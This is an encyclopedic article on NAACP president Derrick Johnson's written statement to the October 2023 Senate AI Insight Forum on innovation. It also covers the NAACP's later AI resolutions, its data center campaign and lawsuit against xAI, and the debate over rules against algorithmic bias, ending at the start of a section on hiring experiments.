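# Derrick Johnson of the NAACP at the Senate AI Insight Forum on innovation

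## The October 2023 forum and what Johnson told senators

On October 24, 2023, Derrick Johnson, the president of the NAACP, joined 20 other guests at a closed US Senate meeting on innovation in artificial intelligence (AI). He also submitted a written statement asking for federal action against algorithmic bias, in which an automated system treats one group worse than another, often because of its training data. The meeting was the second of nine closed AI Insight Forums that Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held with outside experts from September to December 2023. Schumer hoped the series would lead to a broad, bipartisan AI law.

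### The NAACP and its president

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) is a civil rights organization founded in 1909. The NAACP (2023) describes its work as advocacy, agitation and litigation, carried out through a nationwide network of members. Johnson became its 19th president and chief executive in October 2017, according to his official NAACP biography, *Derrick Johnson*. He holds a law degree from a college in Houston and was previously president of the NAACP's Mississippi conference and vice chairman of its national board. He was still president and chief executive in December 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *NAACP CEO Derrick Johnson* (2026).

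Johnson spoke only for the NAACP, not for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (NAACP-LDF), a different organization often confused with it because of their similar names. The NAACP founded the fund in 1940, but the two have been completely separate since 1957, according to Common Dreams' profile, *NAACP Legal Defense Fund*. The fund has its own board, staff, office and budget, according to its *Fact Sheet*.

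### How the forums worked

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023 with his SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of policy objectives for AI. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) recounts his argument that ordinary committee hearings would not be enough. Senators question witnesses in public at a hearing, whereas at the forums four senators moderated while the guests debated one another. The moderators were Democrats Schumer and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

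The four senators later wrote, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, that they had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who too rarely hear each other. More than 150 experts took part in the nine sessions. The first session was general, and the others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security.

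The hosts kept out the press and the public, which allowed for candor but limited the public record. Other senators and their staff could attend, but only the four hosts could ask questions, according to MeriTalk's *Senate working groups AI policy roadmap calls for 32b funding boost*. This arrangement drew wide criticism after the first forum, including from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had attended. For the second forum, Senator Schumer's office published the guests' written statements in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but no transcript. Outsiders depend on what participants told reporters and on the senators' own accounts for anything the guests said aloud.

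### The second forum

The innovation forum took place in the Russell Senate Office Building. Axios reported beforehand that it would run from 3 to 6 p.m., half as long as the first forum. Divided evenly, three hours would have given each of the 21 guests less than nine minutes, even if no senator spoke. More than 65 senators had come in September to see Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. About 20 senators and 60 staff members came to at least part of the October session, attendees said in VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*.

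Eight of the 21 guests were investors or company executives, including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere. The others came from universities, research institutes, nonprofits and the AFL-CIO labor federation. Johnson was the only guest who led a racial justice organization, but others had also worked on discrimination by AI. Alondra Nelson had led the work on the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped develop it.

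Schumer told Black journalists the following month that he had worked to bring in leaders who could speak about the rights of Black Americans. theGrio's *Senator Schumer rings the alarm about harms of AI for Black voters* (2023) lists Johnson among them, along with Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Wiley and Hewitt attended other sessions, Wiley the first and Hewitt the fifth.

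Schumer built the discussion around two terms he had defined a week earlier in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Upcoming Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*. "Transformational" innovation meant advances such as new cures, better education and a safer food supply. "Sustainable" innovation meant the guardrails that limit AI's risks. Racial bias fell under sustainable innovation, as one harm among several. Nelson was not convinced by the division and told Miller that all innovation needed to be transformational, because "the status quo is not sustainable."

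### The written statement

*Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (Johnson, 2023) is short and has three parts, on economic progress, voting rights and criminal justice. It rests on Johnson's claim that the last 40 years have shown that "technology companies have little incentive to regulate their market behavior." He credits innovation with opportunity and convenience, but also holds it partly responsible for concentrated wealth, racial division, hate speech and the loss of privacy. If companies will not restrain themselves, he argues, the federal government must oversee them.

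The part on economic progress is the most general of the three and contains most of Johnson's technical requests. He argues that biased training data (the examples from which an AI system learns) can perpetuate discrimination, and that a more diverse workforce would bring more perspectives to the design of these systems. He gives no example of an AI system treating a worker, borrower or tenant unfairly, so readers have to work out for themselves how biased data leads to economic harm.

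Johnson writes that false information targeted Black Americans, and Black women in particular, during the 2022 election. Some messages gave wrong polling places, wrong dates or invented identification rules to confuse and discourage Black voters. Others made false accusations against Black politicians and activists, or misrepresented candidates and policies to divide Black communities. The worst urged violence against Black people's participation in elections. The falsehoods spread through social media and fake news websites. During and after the election, the NAACP worked with other groups to counter them in a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit.

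Johnson does not attribute any of these 2022 falsehoods to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. He treats it as a future danger with the "potential to undermine the credibility of the electoral process" and to keep people from voting. His evidence here is about online disinformation in general, and from it he predicts what AI could do.

The first of Johnson's two criminal justice examples is the FBI's fingerprint database, which he says includes people arrested for crimes but does not correct for dismissals and exonerations. He argues that police patrol Black communities too heavily and so arrest more Black men, who therefore make up a larger share of the database than of the population. Because background checks draw on the database, he says, this imbalance can harm people in civil life as well as in criminal cases. Johnson uses the example to show how an AI system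 could inherit bias from the practices that produced its data, but a fingerprint database need not involve AI, and he does not identify a system trained on these records.

Johnson's second example is facial recognition in public housing. He writes that housing authorities have paid for cameras with facial recognition and use them to identify and monitor residents' visitors, and that the Department of Housing and Urban Development was working on the problem. He argues that people in public housing should have as much privacy as people with higher incomes, an objection that would apply even if the cameras recognized every face correctly. He cites no source for either example.

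Johnson also makes his clearest concessions in this part. He writes that AI can sort large volumes of data quickly and can lead to more accurate investigations by helping police mine data and analyze evidence. He also sees "potential for improvements in efficiency and fairness." He asks for a balance between these benefits and the technology's limits, and he never calls for a ban on facial recognition or any other use of AI.

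### What Johnson asked for

Johnson scatters his requests through the text. Collected, they come to nine:

1. Developers should train AI on representative data, covering "the full spectrum of human experiences."
2. Policymakers should require companies to make transparency a priority, and oversight should extend to the data, the algorithms and the possible sources of bias.
3. There must be accountability mechanisms for harmful outcomes.
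4. AI systems need rigorous testing throughout their development, and regular audits with third-party verification to find and correct bias.
5. The teams that build AI should reflect the diversity of the communities it affects.
6. Government and regulatory agencies should set and enforce standards for AI, including safeguards against racial bias and discrimination.
7. Social media platforms must answer for spreading false information, and lawmakers should address disinformation while protecting free speech.
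8. People need technology literacy and critical thinking, so that trusted members of a community can tell reliable information from falsehood and pass it on.
9. Communities that AI affects should have a say in decisions about AI policy and use.

The fourth request is close to a bias audit, which tests whether a system's results differ by race, sex or another protected trait and is ideally done by an outside party. Johnson's wording leaves open whether an outside firm would run the whole test or only confirm the findings of a company that tested its own product. These are quite different safeguards if, as Johnson holds, companies have little incentive to police themselves.

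Johnson's statement sets out a direction for policy but leaves nearly all of the design to Congress. He names no bill for senators to support, although the NAACP had endorsed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act and valued its civil rights safeguards. He does not say which agency should handle enforcement, and he mentions the FBI and the housing department only in his examples. He proposes no penalty for a company that skips or fails an audit, and he does not say how large a difference between racial groups would count as bias.

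### What was said in the room

Johnson wrote the statement as a speech, opening with "Good afternoon" and ending by thanking the hosts for the invitation. It is unknown whether he delivered it as written. Miller, VentureBeat, FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer's second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023) and Engadget's *The US Senate and Silicon Valley reconvene for a second AI Insight Forum* name him as a guest, but none reports what he said.

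The accounts of the discussion cover funding in much more detail. Schumer asked for a show of hands on whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding, and Venkatasubramanian told TIME that every hand went up. Taken literally, that includes Johnson's, and these accounts contain no other trace of him. The amount associated with the vote was at least $32 billion a year for nondefense purposes. It came from the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body that had proposed in 2021 reaching that level in steps of $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion.

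It is less clear how many guests backed the $32 billion figure. In *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, Schumer said "almost all" of the experts called for sustained investment. A day later, in *Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*, he told the Senate that just about everybody saw $32 billion as "a floor, not a ceiling." According to the hosts' official summary, all attendees agreed to the commission's levels. Johnson's written statement does not mention research funding.

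The participants disagreed more about regulation. Andreessen had published a manifesto against regulating technology the week before. Evan Smith, who runs the supply-chain company Altana, called him "provocative" but described the debate as healthy. Smith also heard a proposal for a new federal agency to license all AI, and was glad that others objected firmly. Rounds told FedScoop that participants disagreed about privacy, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and who controls the data that AI learns from. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, complained that nobody else would discuss those risks. Venkatasubramanian was pleasantly surprised by how many of the business guests argued for regulation.

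Miller lists racial and gender bias among the topics discussed, and Schumer said in his closing remarks that bias was a harm sustainable innovation should reduce. In his floor speech the next day, Schumer came close to Johnson's premise, saying that it was "not reasonable to expect all companies to act on their own." He did not credit Johnson with the idea, which many others in Washington shared. Venkatasubramanian wanted more time on specific regulatory frameworks and told VentureBeat that the lack of a forum devoted to civil rights "continues to be a problem." The fourth forum, held eight days after this one and focused on high-impact uses, covered discrimination law and the auditing of AI systems. Its guests included representatives of the National Urban League and the National Fair Housing Alliance, but none from the NAACP.

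The hosts summarized the innovation session in the Senate AI roadmap, their May 2024 policy document on what Senate committees should work on. They wrote that participants wanted the benefits of AI to reach "underserved communities", and they listed suggestions, including better digital infrastructure, more immigration of skilled workers and avoiding "regulatory roadblocks" that could harm competition. The summary does not mention race, bias or audits.

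## The NAACP's positions on AI beyond the forum

Johnson named no bill in his 2023 statement, but the NAACP had already endorsed one that addressed many of the same issues. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill of 2022, would have been the first general US law on personal data. It would have barred companies from collecting, using or sharing data in ways that discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. Large companies whose algorithms posed a serious risk of harm would have had to assess them every year, including for unequal effects by race, and send the results to the Federal Trade Commission. Developers would also have had to examine an algorithm's design and training data before using it in important decisions. A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it.

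The bill specified details that Johnson later left open, including which companies had to act, how often, and which agency would receive their findings. It did not require outside audits, so on that point it was weaker than his request for third-party verification. It would also have overridden most state privacy laws, though not state civil rights laws. By endorsing the bill, the NAACP accepted that tradeoff on privacy, but it later opposed preemption of state AI laws, meaning federal action that overrides or blocks them.

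### The 2024 resolution on bias in AI

Johnson testified at the forum as president, whereas decisions of the NAACP's annual convention bind its board, officers and all units, with some exceptions. Under the rules at the front of the NAACP's *Resolutions* (2024), a local unit votes for a proposal at a regular meeting and sends it to the national office by May 1, or the president submits one himself. The convention then acts on the proposals, and resolutions become official policy once the national board ratifies them. The convention took up a resolution on AI in Las Vegas on July 16, 2024, almost nine months after the forum, and the board ratified it on October 19.

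The NAACP's *Ensuring Representation and Eliminating Bias in Artificial Intelligence* starts from the same premise as Johnson's statement. The NAACP argues that training data has underrepresented African Americans, so services that rely on it are less accurate and less fair for them. After Johnson asked developers to use representative data, the NAACP promised to endorse legislation that would require them to do so "across all sectors."

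The position on audits changed more. Johnson had asked for third-party verification, whereas in the resolution the NAACP demands "regular auditing by government entities." Companies could then no longer choose their own auditors, but the agencies would need skilled staff and legal access to private systems. The NAACP did not say which agency should conduct the audits or how Congress should pay for them.

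On criminal justice, the NAACP asked for "strict regulations" to prevent racial bias and misidentification in policing, sentencing and parole. At the forum, Johnson had discussed fingerprint records and cameras, but not sentencing or parole. Neither he nor the NAACP asked for a ban.

The NAACP went further on housing and lending, where it promised to "advocate against the use of AI" in decisions "that risk perpetuating historical injustices." This could mean that it opposes all AI in lending, since any system that learns from past loans could repeat past discrimination, or that it opposes only the systems that turn out to do so. The second reading fits better with the demand for regular audits in the same resolution, since audits would serve little purpose if the NAACP objected to every system whatever the results.

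Two other additions concern AI that may be working as its makers intended. The NAACP called for rules to protect Black storytellers, actors and other creative workers against unauthorized exploitation and misrepresentation. It also asked for a stronger safety net for workers who lose their jobs to AI, including unemployment insurance and retraining. More accurate or representative systems would not solve either problem, and could make the first one worse if a company improved its training data by taking Black people's voices, faces and writing without permission. Developers could make their data more representative and still respect creative workers' rights by getting consent and paying for the material, though this would cost more.

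The resolution also covers schools, where AI should not reinforce existing inequalities, and hiring, where tools should be transparent and offer equal opportunity. It omits Johnson's request for more diverse development teams and does not specify how large a racial difference counts as bias.

The NAACP did choose a legal test in another 2024 resolution, on broadband access. It praised the Federal Communications Commission for a rule based on disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The alternative is to prove that a company meant to discriminate, which the NAACP called "nearly impossible." The resolution does not mention AI, but the same argument applies, since few developers intend to build a biased system.

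The NAACP returned to online falsehoods a year later in its *Resolutions* (2025), taking a more cautious position than Johnson, who had called for platforms to answer for spreading them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The NAACP rejected both simply repealing the law and leaving it as it is. It warned that removing the protection for recommendation algorithms could reduce the spread of hate speech but also hide Black activism, and that quick-removal rules could silence the people they were meant to protect. It asked Congress to study the effects carefully before any reform.

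### Health care

In 2024 the NAACP asked for diagnostic tools and treatments that work equally well for every racial group. At its 2025 convention, it addressed medical formulas that include a patient's race, giving kidney disease as an example. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a widely used 2009 equation raised the estimate by about 16% for patients recorded as Black. A higher estimate makes a patient look healthier, which can delay a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. Two leading kidney organizations have recommended alternatives since 2021, but the NAACP noted that barriers to wider use remained.

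In Johnson's fingerprint example, unequal policing could enter an AI system unnoticed through its data, whereas the kidney equation included race by design. Anyone who reads the formula can see the adjustment and remove it. Removing race from a system that learns from records is less effective, because other information, such as an address, can stand in for it.

The resolution's title calls for the "elimination" of race-based equations, but in the text the NAACP opposes them only where there is evidence of unequal outcomes and worsening inequities. The NAACP also described definitions of race in medicine as "harmful and inaccurate." Taken literally, that description would undermine its other demands, since an auditor cannot compare results for Black and white patients without knowing each patient's race. The positions are compatible if hospitals record race to check a tool's results but keep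 it out of the calculation.

The same resolution is clearer about who should act than Johnson's statement is. The NAACP wanted enforcement of Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs, to include public reporting by algorithm developers. It also asked the federal government, the states and state attorneys general for laws and investigations to keep racial bias out of algorithms.

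In December 2025 the NAACP published a 75-page blueprint for AI in medicine that called for bias audits and "equity-first" standards. In November 2026 the NAACP published another report with the drug company Sanofi. The partnership contrasts with Johnson's distrust of technology companies in 2023. Working with a drug company may help the NAACP reach people who develop and buy medical AI. But Sanofi also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate health care, which is relevant when judging the report's recommendations.

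### The turn to data centers

Johnson did not mention the environment in 2023, but by 2025 the NAACP was also campaigning about AI data centers. In a resolution from that year's convention, it argued that data centers strain electricity and water supplies, add to air pollution, and are often built in low-income communities without bringing lasting jobs. It cited an Indiana utility's estimate that a handful of local data centers would use more electricity by 2030 than all the state's households. It gave no comparable figure for how often developers choose low-income areas.

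The NAACP asked for standardized public reporting on water, energy and emissions. It also demanded community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer promises residents things such as jobs or clean energy. It borrowed the term "algorithmic impact assessment" from the debate about bias. The term usually means a study of how an automated system affects people, but the NAACP used it for disclosure of a data center's environmental threats.

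After nearly 70 advocates, lawyers and NAACP leaders met in Memphis in 2025, the NAACP published guiding principles for communities facing new data centers. The principles include community-owned renewable energy, tax accountability for companies, and public, legally binding commitments. In December, more than 100 people attended a three-day strategy summit where Johnson was among the speakers, according to the NAACP (2025).

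The NAACP followed with detailed recommendations on January 8, 2026. The NAACP (2026) advises communities to call for moratoriums "when needed" on new and expanding AI data centers. A pause should last until residents have full information about a project, monitoring of air, water and soil, and comprehensive oversight. The moratoriums are therefore temporary in principle, but the NAACP does not define comprehensive oversight, so a community could reasonably keep a pause in place for a long time.

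The NAACP's other recommendations apply whether or not there is a pause. It says communities should oppose nondisclosure agreements that hide deals from residents and ask officials to study the combined effects of several data centers in one region. It also says developers should pay for changes to the electricity grid and supply their own new clean energy. They should not build on wetlands or on Superfund sites, which the federal government has listed for cleanup because they are so polluted. The NAACP encourages its supporters to attend zoning meetings and run for the local offices that make these decisions.

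Johnson presented the plan at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. The NAACP (2026) quoted him as saying, "Our communities deserve to lead decision-making where they live." In 2023 he had asked only that affected communities have a say. The announcement goes further than his statement and calls for the communities' "consent" before a company builds or expands a data center, which would amount to a local veto.

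Local branches can use the plan to negotiate over data centers as well as to block them. *NAACP pushes for tougher data center accountability* (Brown, 2026) reports that when St. Louis was considering a $3 billion data center, the city's NAACP branch urged leaders to make sure Black residents shared in the benefits as well as the burdens.

### The lawsuit against xAI

The campaign's main legal test is against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since merged with SpaceX. Lawyers for the NAACP first threatened to sue in June 2025 over pollution from the company's Memphis data center. An NAACP resolution cited that threat and said regulators had failed to hold xAI fully accountable. At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the site had risen 79% since it began operating in 2024. That figure does not measure the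 change in average exposure or how much of the increase came from xAI.

In April 2026 the NAACP sued over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power a data center called Colossus 2. The NAACP, represented by the environmental law groups Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, claims that xAI ran the turbines without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. Regulators use these permits to set pollution limits and require controls, so a plant without one can avoid both. The act allows private citizens to sue over violations.

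The NAACP's campaign page, *Stop Dirty Data Centers*, gives the number of turbines in the suit as 27, while Bode puts it at 57 in Techdirt. The plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and up to 180 tons of fine particles each year, according to Southern Environmental Law Center figures that Bode quotes. The center says this probably makes the plant the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in greater Memphis, which already fails national smog standards. The plant's actual emissions could be lower than these figures.

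The legal question is whether the turbines needed permits, so the NAACP can win without proving racial discrimination. The race of the people living nearby helps explain why a civil rights organization brought the case. A permit case is easier to argue than a typical complaint about a biased algorithm, where the two sides may disagree about what fairness means and the company holds most of the evidence.

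xAI asked the court to dismiss the suit on several grounds. It argued that the Clean Air Act did not entitle these plaintiffs to sue, and that the turbines were "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan, a category associated with vehicles and other movable engines. It also argued that citizen suits are unconstitutional because they hand private groups an enforcement power that belongs to the president.

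The Trump administration sided with xAI. In June, Moon (2026) reported in *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution* that the department had asked the court to dismiss the case. In September, the department asked Judge Debra Brown either to let it join the suit or to pause the case while it appealed. It described the data center as critical to military efforts, according to *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026). xAI similarly told a federal appeals court that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting.

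In October Brown let the government join the suit but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). By October 24 the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it did have that power, Moltzen reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). The dispute matters beyond Southaven because this power would let the government cancel citizen suits whenever it disagreed with them, weakening what Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls "an essential backstop" for when regulators fail to act.

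Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. She held that the plaintiffs could sue, that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, and that citizen suits are constitutional, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Ireland also reported the decision in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling removes one of xAI's main defenses at this stage, but Brown has not decided whether the company broke the law.

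### Johnson's later remarks on AI

Johnson has presented the lawsuit as part of the NAACP's traditional work. In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Lawyer Links Data Center Fight to Civil Rights Legacy*, he said environmental justice was as "important as any other civil rights issue" and that the suit was meant to "shed light" on the effects of data centers.

The NAACP was considering legal action against at least three more companies that build AI infrastructure on a huge scale, according to CFi.CN's *NAACP拟诉三大AI巨头 敦促企业投资多元人才* (2026), a short Chinese-language report of December 3. The report does not name the companies, and it attributes the remarks to the organization's president without naming Johnson. The president said he did not oppose expanding AI infrastructure, which he considered vital to American competitiveness, but would go to court if companies misused natural resources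 and harmed their neighbors. He also wanted governments to reconsider the tax breaks they give data centers.

This is compatible with a temporary moratorium, but harder to reconcile with local consent. If the country needs more data centers and every community may refuse one, some may not get built. Johnson's argument about competitiveness is also close to the one the administration uses to defend xAI, although he does not accept that it excuses pollution. The NAACP's goals of better medical and educational AI add to the tension, because those systems would also need computing power. Their benefits could reach people across the country, while the exhaust from a gas turbine mostly affects those who live near it. The NAACP mainly relies on community benefits agreements to compensate these residents, but the agreements cannot make polluted air safe to breathe.

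In the same remarks, Johnson returned to workforce diversity, which he had raised in 2023 but which was absent from the 2024 resolution. He warned that companies cutting back their diversity efforts would overlook talented people and compete at a disadvantage, since AI could make a business more efficient but could not replace human creativity. He also argued that technology companies that profit from publicly funded research should pay a fair share for public resources. That argument was absent from his 2023 statement and from published accounts of the forum's discussion of research funding.

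## The argument over rules against biased AI

Opponents of the rules Johnson asked for argue that they would delay useful technology, duplicate civil rights law or make AI less accurate. The strength of these objections depends partly on how much harm biased systems do and whether audits can find it.

### Innovation and delay

Marc Andreessen, who attended the same forum as Johnson, had argued in his manifesto the week before that AI "can save lives — if we let it". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes this line along with his hopes for medicine. According to 404 Media, he also wrote that any slowdown "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". On this view, regulators should count the patients a delayed product would have saved as well as the people a faulty one would harm. They may easily overlook the first group,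 because people rarely learn that an unreleased product could have helped them.

Andreessen also had an answer to Johnson's worry about who benefits. Shin (2023) reported that Andreessen, in a June 2023 essay, described technology companies as "highly motivated to drive down their prices" until everyone can buy the product, as happened with cars and mobile phones. In the same essay he dismissed fears about AI spreading hate speech and misinformation, blaming "partisan social engineers", according to Fortune (2023). His manifesto named as an enemy "regulatory capture", in which established companies turn rules to their own advantage. His investment firm, a16z, has since argued that laws on model development would make it harder for small companies to compete with large platforms. It prefers enforcing existing law and tailoring any new law to risks that evidence supports.

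The argument about prices works for people who buy AI, but a job applicant cannot replace an employer's screening software with a fairer product. The firm's position is also narrower than the manifesto's, because it objects mainly to rules on how companies build models. Requiring representative training data, as Johnson requested, would be such a rule, but the firm has less reason to oppose an audit of a hiring tool already in use.

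Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, rejected the idea that safety and innovation conflict. "That's a false choice," she told Axios the day before the forum. In *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), she gave the example of a small business owner considering an AI hiring tool. The owner cannot tell whether the tool discriminates, and buying it could lead to a lawsuit or to missing good candidates. Common standards would make the owner more willing to adopt AI, so regulation could enlarge the market.

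Givens wanted Congress to require audits or impact assessments both when a company develops a system and while customers use it. She warned against letting companies "self-certify compliance with a vague set of standards", a risk that Johnson's wording left open. She also asked for research money because methods for measuring and reducing bias still needed work. That request complicates her argument, because an audit based on poor methods would add costs without giving the buyer much reason for confidence.

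### Whether existing law is enough

Illegal discrimination is still illegal when a computer does it. Carl Szabo, a lawyer for the technology trade group NetChoice, told a House committee that the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act already constrain AI in employment, credit and housing "to prevent disparate impacts" (*Testimony of Carl Szabo*, 2024). He conceded that current law might not address every harm perfectly. NetChoice (2023) had listed agencies that could already act on bias in hiring, lending and housing, and had named the US Sentencing Commission for bias in policing and sentencing. That last match is weaker, because the commission writes federal sentencing guidelines and does not supervise police departments. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, also cited the Civil Rights Act and wanted the government to enforce existing laws "as written,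 without overstepping."

Szabo's argument relies on disparate impact, which requires no proof of motive. In an employment case, workers first show that a specific practice produces a large statistical gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as serving a legitimate business purpose, but the workers still win if they identify a less discriminatory alternative.

The Trump administration has since tried to narrow this protection. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the employment commission's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office argued that employers should be liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. To defend a practice, they would only need to show that it was rational, convenient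 or helpful for a valid business purpose. Most résumé-screening software would pass that test because it saves recruiters time.

The opinion does not bind the courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. But the claim that existing law is enough was stronger when Szabo made it than at the end of 2026. Existing law also works mostly after the fact. A rejected applicant has to suspect that software played a part and then obtain the employer's figures, whereas a mandatory audit would produce those figures before anyone sued.

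### Whether anti-bias rules falsify results

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 introduced the more fundamental objection that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025).

The argument is most persuasive in a case like lending. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 10 of every 100 applicants in one group will fail to repay a loan, and 20 of every 100 in another. Differences in family wealth could cause that gap without any error in the model. A lender that had to approve both groups at the same rate would need to misstate some applicants' risk or use a different cutoff for each group. The Justice Department (2026) objected to the Colorado law on similar grounds in April, when it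 asked to join a lawsuit by xAI. It argued that making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department said in its complaint that the law "compels discrimination". According to Barnes & Thornburg, it also said that liability based on "statistics alone" pushes companies to design with demographics in mind. The department also objected to the law's exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

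In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recast the objection as a claim about consumer deception. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), the FTC reasons that companies lead customers to expect AI to pursue the user's goals as accurately as it can. A company that secretly steers its AI's answers toward another goal therefore deceives them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Ordinary errors do not count as deception, but training a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts might. The FTC said that training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses could break the law (Rozen and Godoy, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, 2026). It added that federal law would override conflicting state laws (FTC, 2026).

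The theory has a gap. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by telling customers clearly what its model aims to do, so a state law that allows such disclosure does not force anyone to deceive. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey the FTC Act as well. Colorado's original law, which the state has since replaced, did not expressly require ideological bias, as Tech Policy Press points out. The FTC could still argue that such laws encourage companies to make changes that are hard to disclose fully.

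Critics also reject the assumption that an uncorrected model is accurate. The State Attorneys General (2026) replied that AI models are "not inherently unbiased" and that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug." The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that more than a decade of work on AI systems contradicts the FTC.

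Both sides can be right about different systems. If police patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, a model trained on arrests may predict arrests well but crime badly, and correcting it would make its crime predictions more accurate. In the lending example, equal approval rates would make the lender's decisions less accurate. But disparate impact law does not automatically require equal rates, because a lender can defend a practice that serves a legitimate need.

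Researchers could settle the question for a particular system by comparing its predictions, before and after a correction, with what later happened to people in each group. But nobody learns whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. To find out, a lender would have to approve some of these applicants at random.

### The evidence for Johnson's examples

The evidence for Johnson's complaint about FBI records is solid but old. *The Attorney General's Report on Criminal History Background Checks* (2006) found that about half of the FBI's arrest records lacked a final outcome. States have improved slowly since. *Criminal History Records* (Government Accountability Office, 2015) reported that 20 states had outcomes for more than three quarters of their arrest records in 2012, up from 16 in 2006.

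An employer who receives an incomplete record sees an arrest but not the dismissal or acquittal that followed. This does the most harm to people the courts cleared. If police arrest Black men at higher rates, as Johnson argues, more of them will face this problem. An AI system that screened applicants using the same records would repeat the error, although the records do not show how often that happens.

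In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The advice had outlined employers' legal obligations when they use arrest and conviction records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*), so employers now have less federal guidance on how to treat these records.

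Some public housing authorities also use facial recognition. MacMillan (2023), in the Washington Post investigation *Eyes on the poor*, described housing authorities that used federal safety grants to buy cameras, some with facial recognition. In Scott County, Virginia, the system looked for people the authority had barred from the property. In 2023, the housing department stopped new grant recipients from spending this money on facial recognition, but the restriction did not remove existing cameras or cover other funding. The Government Accountability Office (2025), in *Rental Housing*, recommended that the department give housing authorities more specific directions on using the technology.

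These cases support Johnson's point about privacy more than a claim about racial error. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, but the most accurate systems showed much smaller differences. To find out whether residents face the same problem, investigators would need to know which software each authority uses and how often it produces false matches.

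The evidence that false or divisive messages targeted Black voters is strong for the 2016 and 2020 elections, but weaker for 2022, the election Johnson chose. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that Russian operatives had targeted Black Americans more than any other group around the 2016 election. In 2020 two political operatives sent robocalls to Black neighborhoods warning that voting by mail would expose people to the police and debt collectors. Johnson listed several kinds of falsehood for 2022 but did not say how many messages there were or how many people saw them.

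In 2024, the BBC found dozens of AI-generated images that showed Black people supporting Donald Trump, but no evidence that his campaign had made them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined uses of AI in elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Their findings weaken the prediction that AI would transform election disinformation, but do not measure the effect on Black voters. Measuring that would require platform data on who saw particular messages, matched with records of who voted.

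### Hiring experiments

Researchers can test for bias more directly in hiring. They send a model the same résumé under different names, so any consistent gap in the scores comes from the name.

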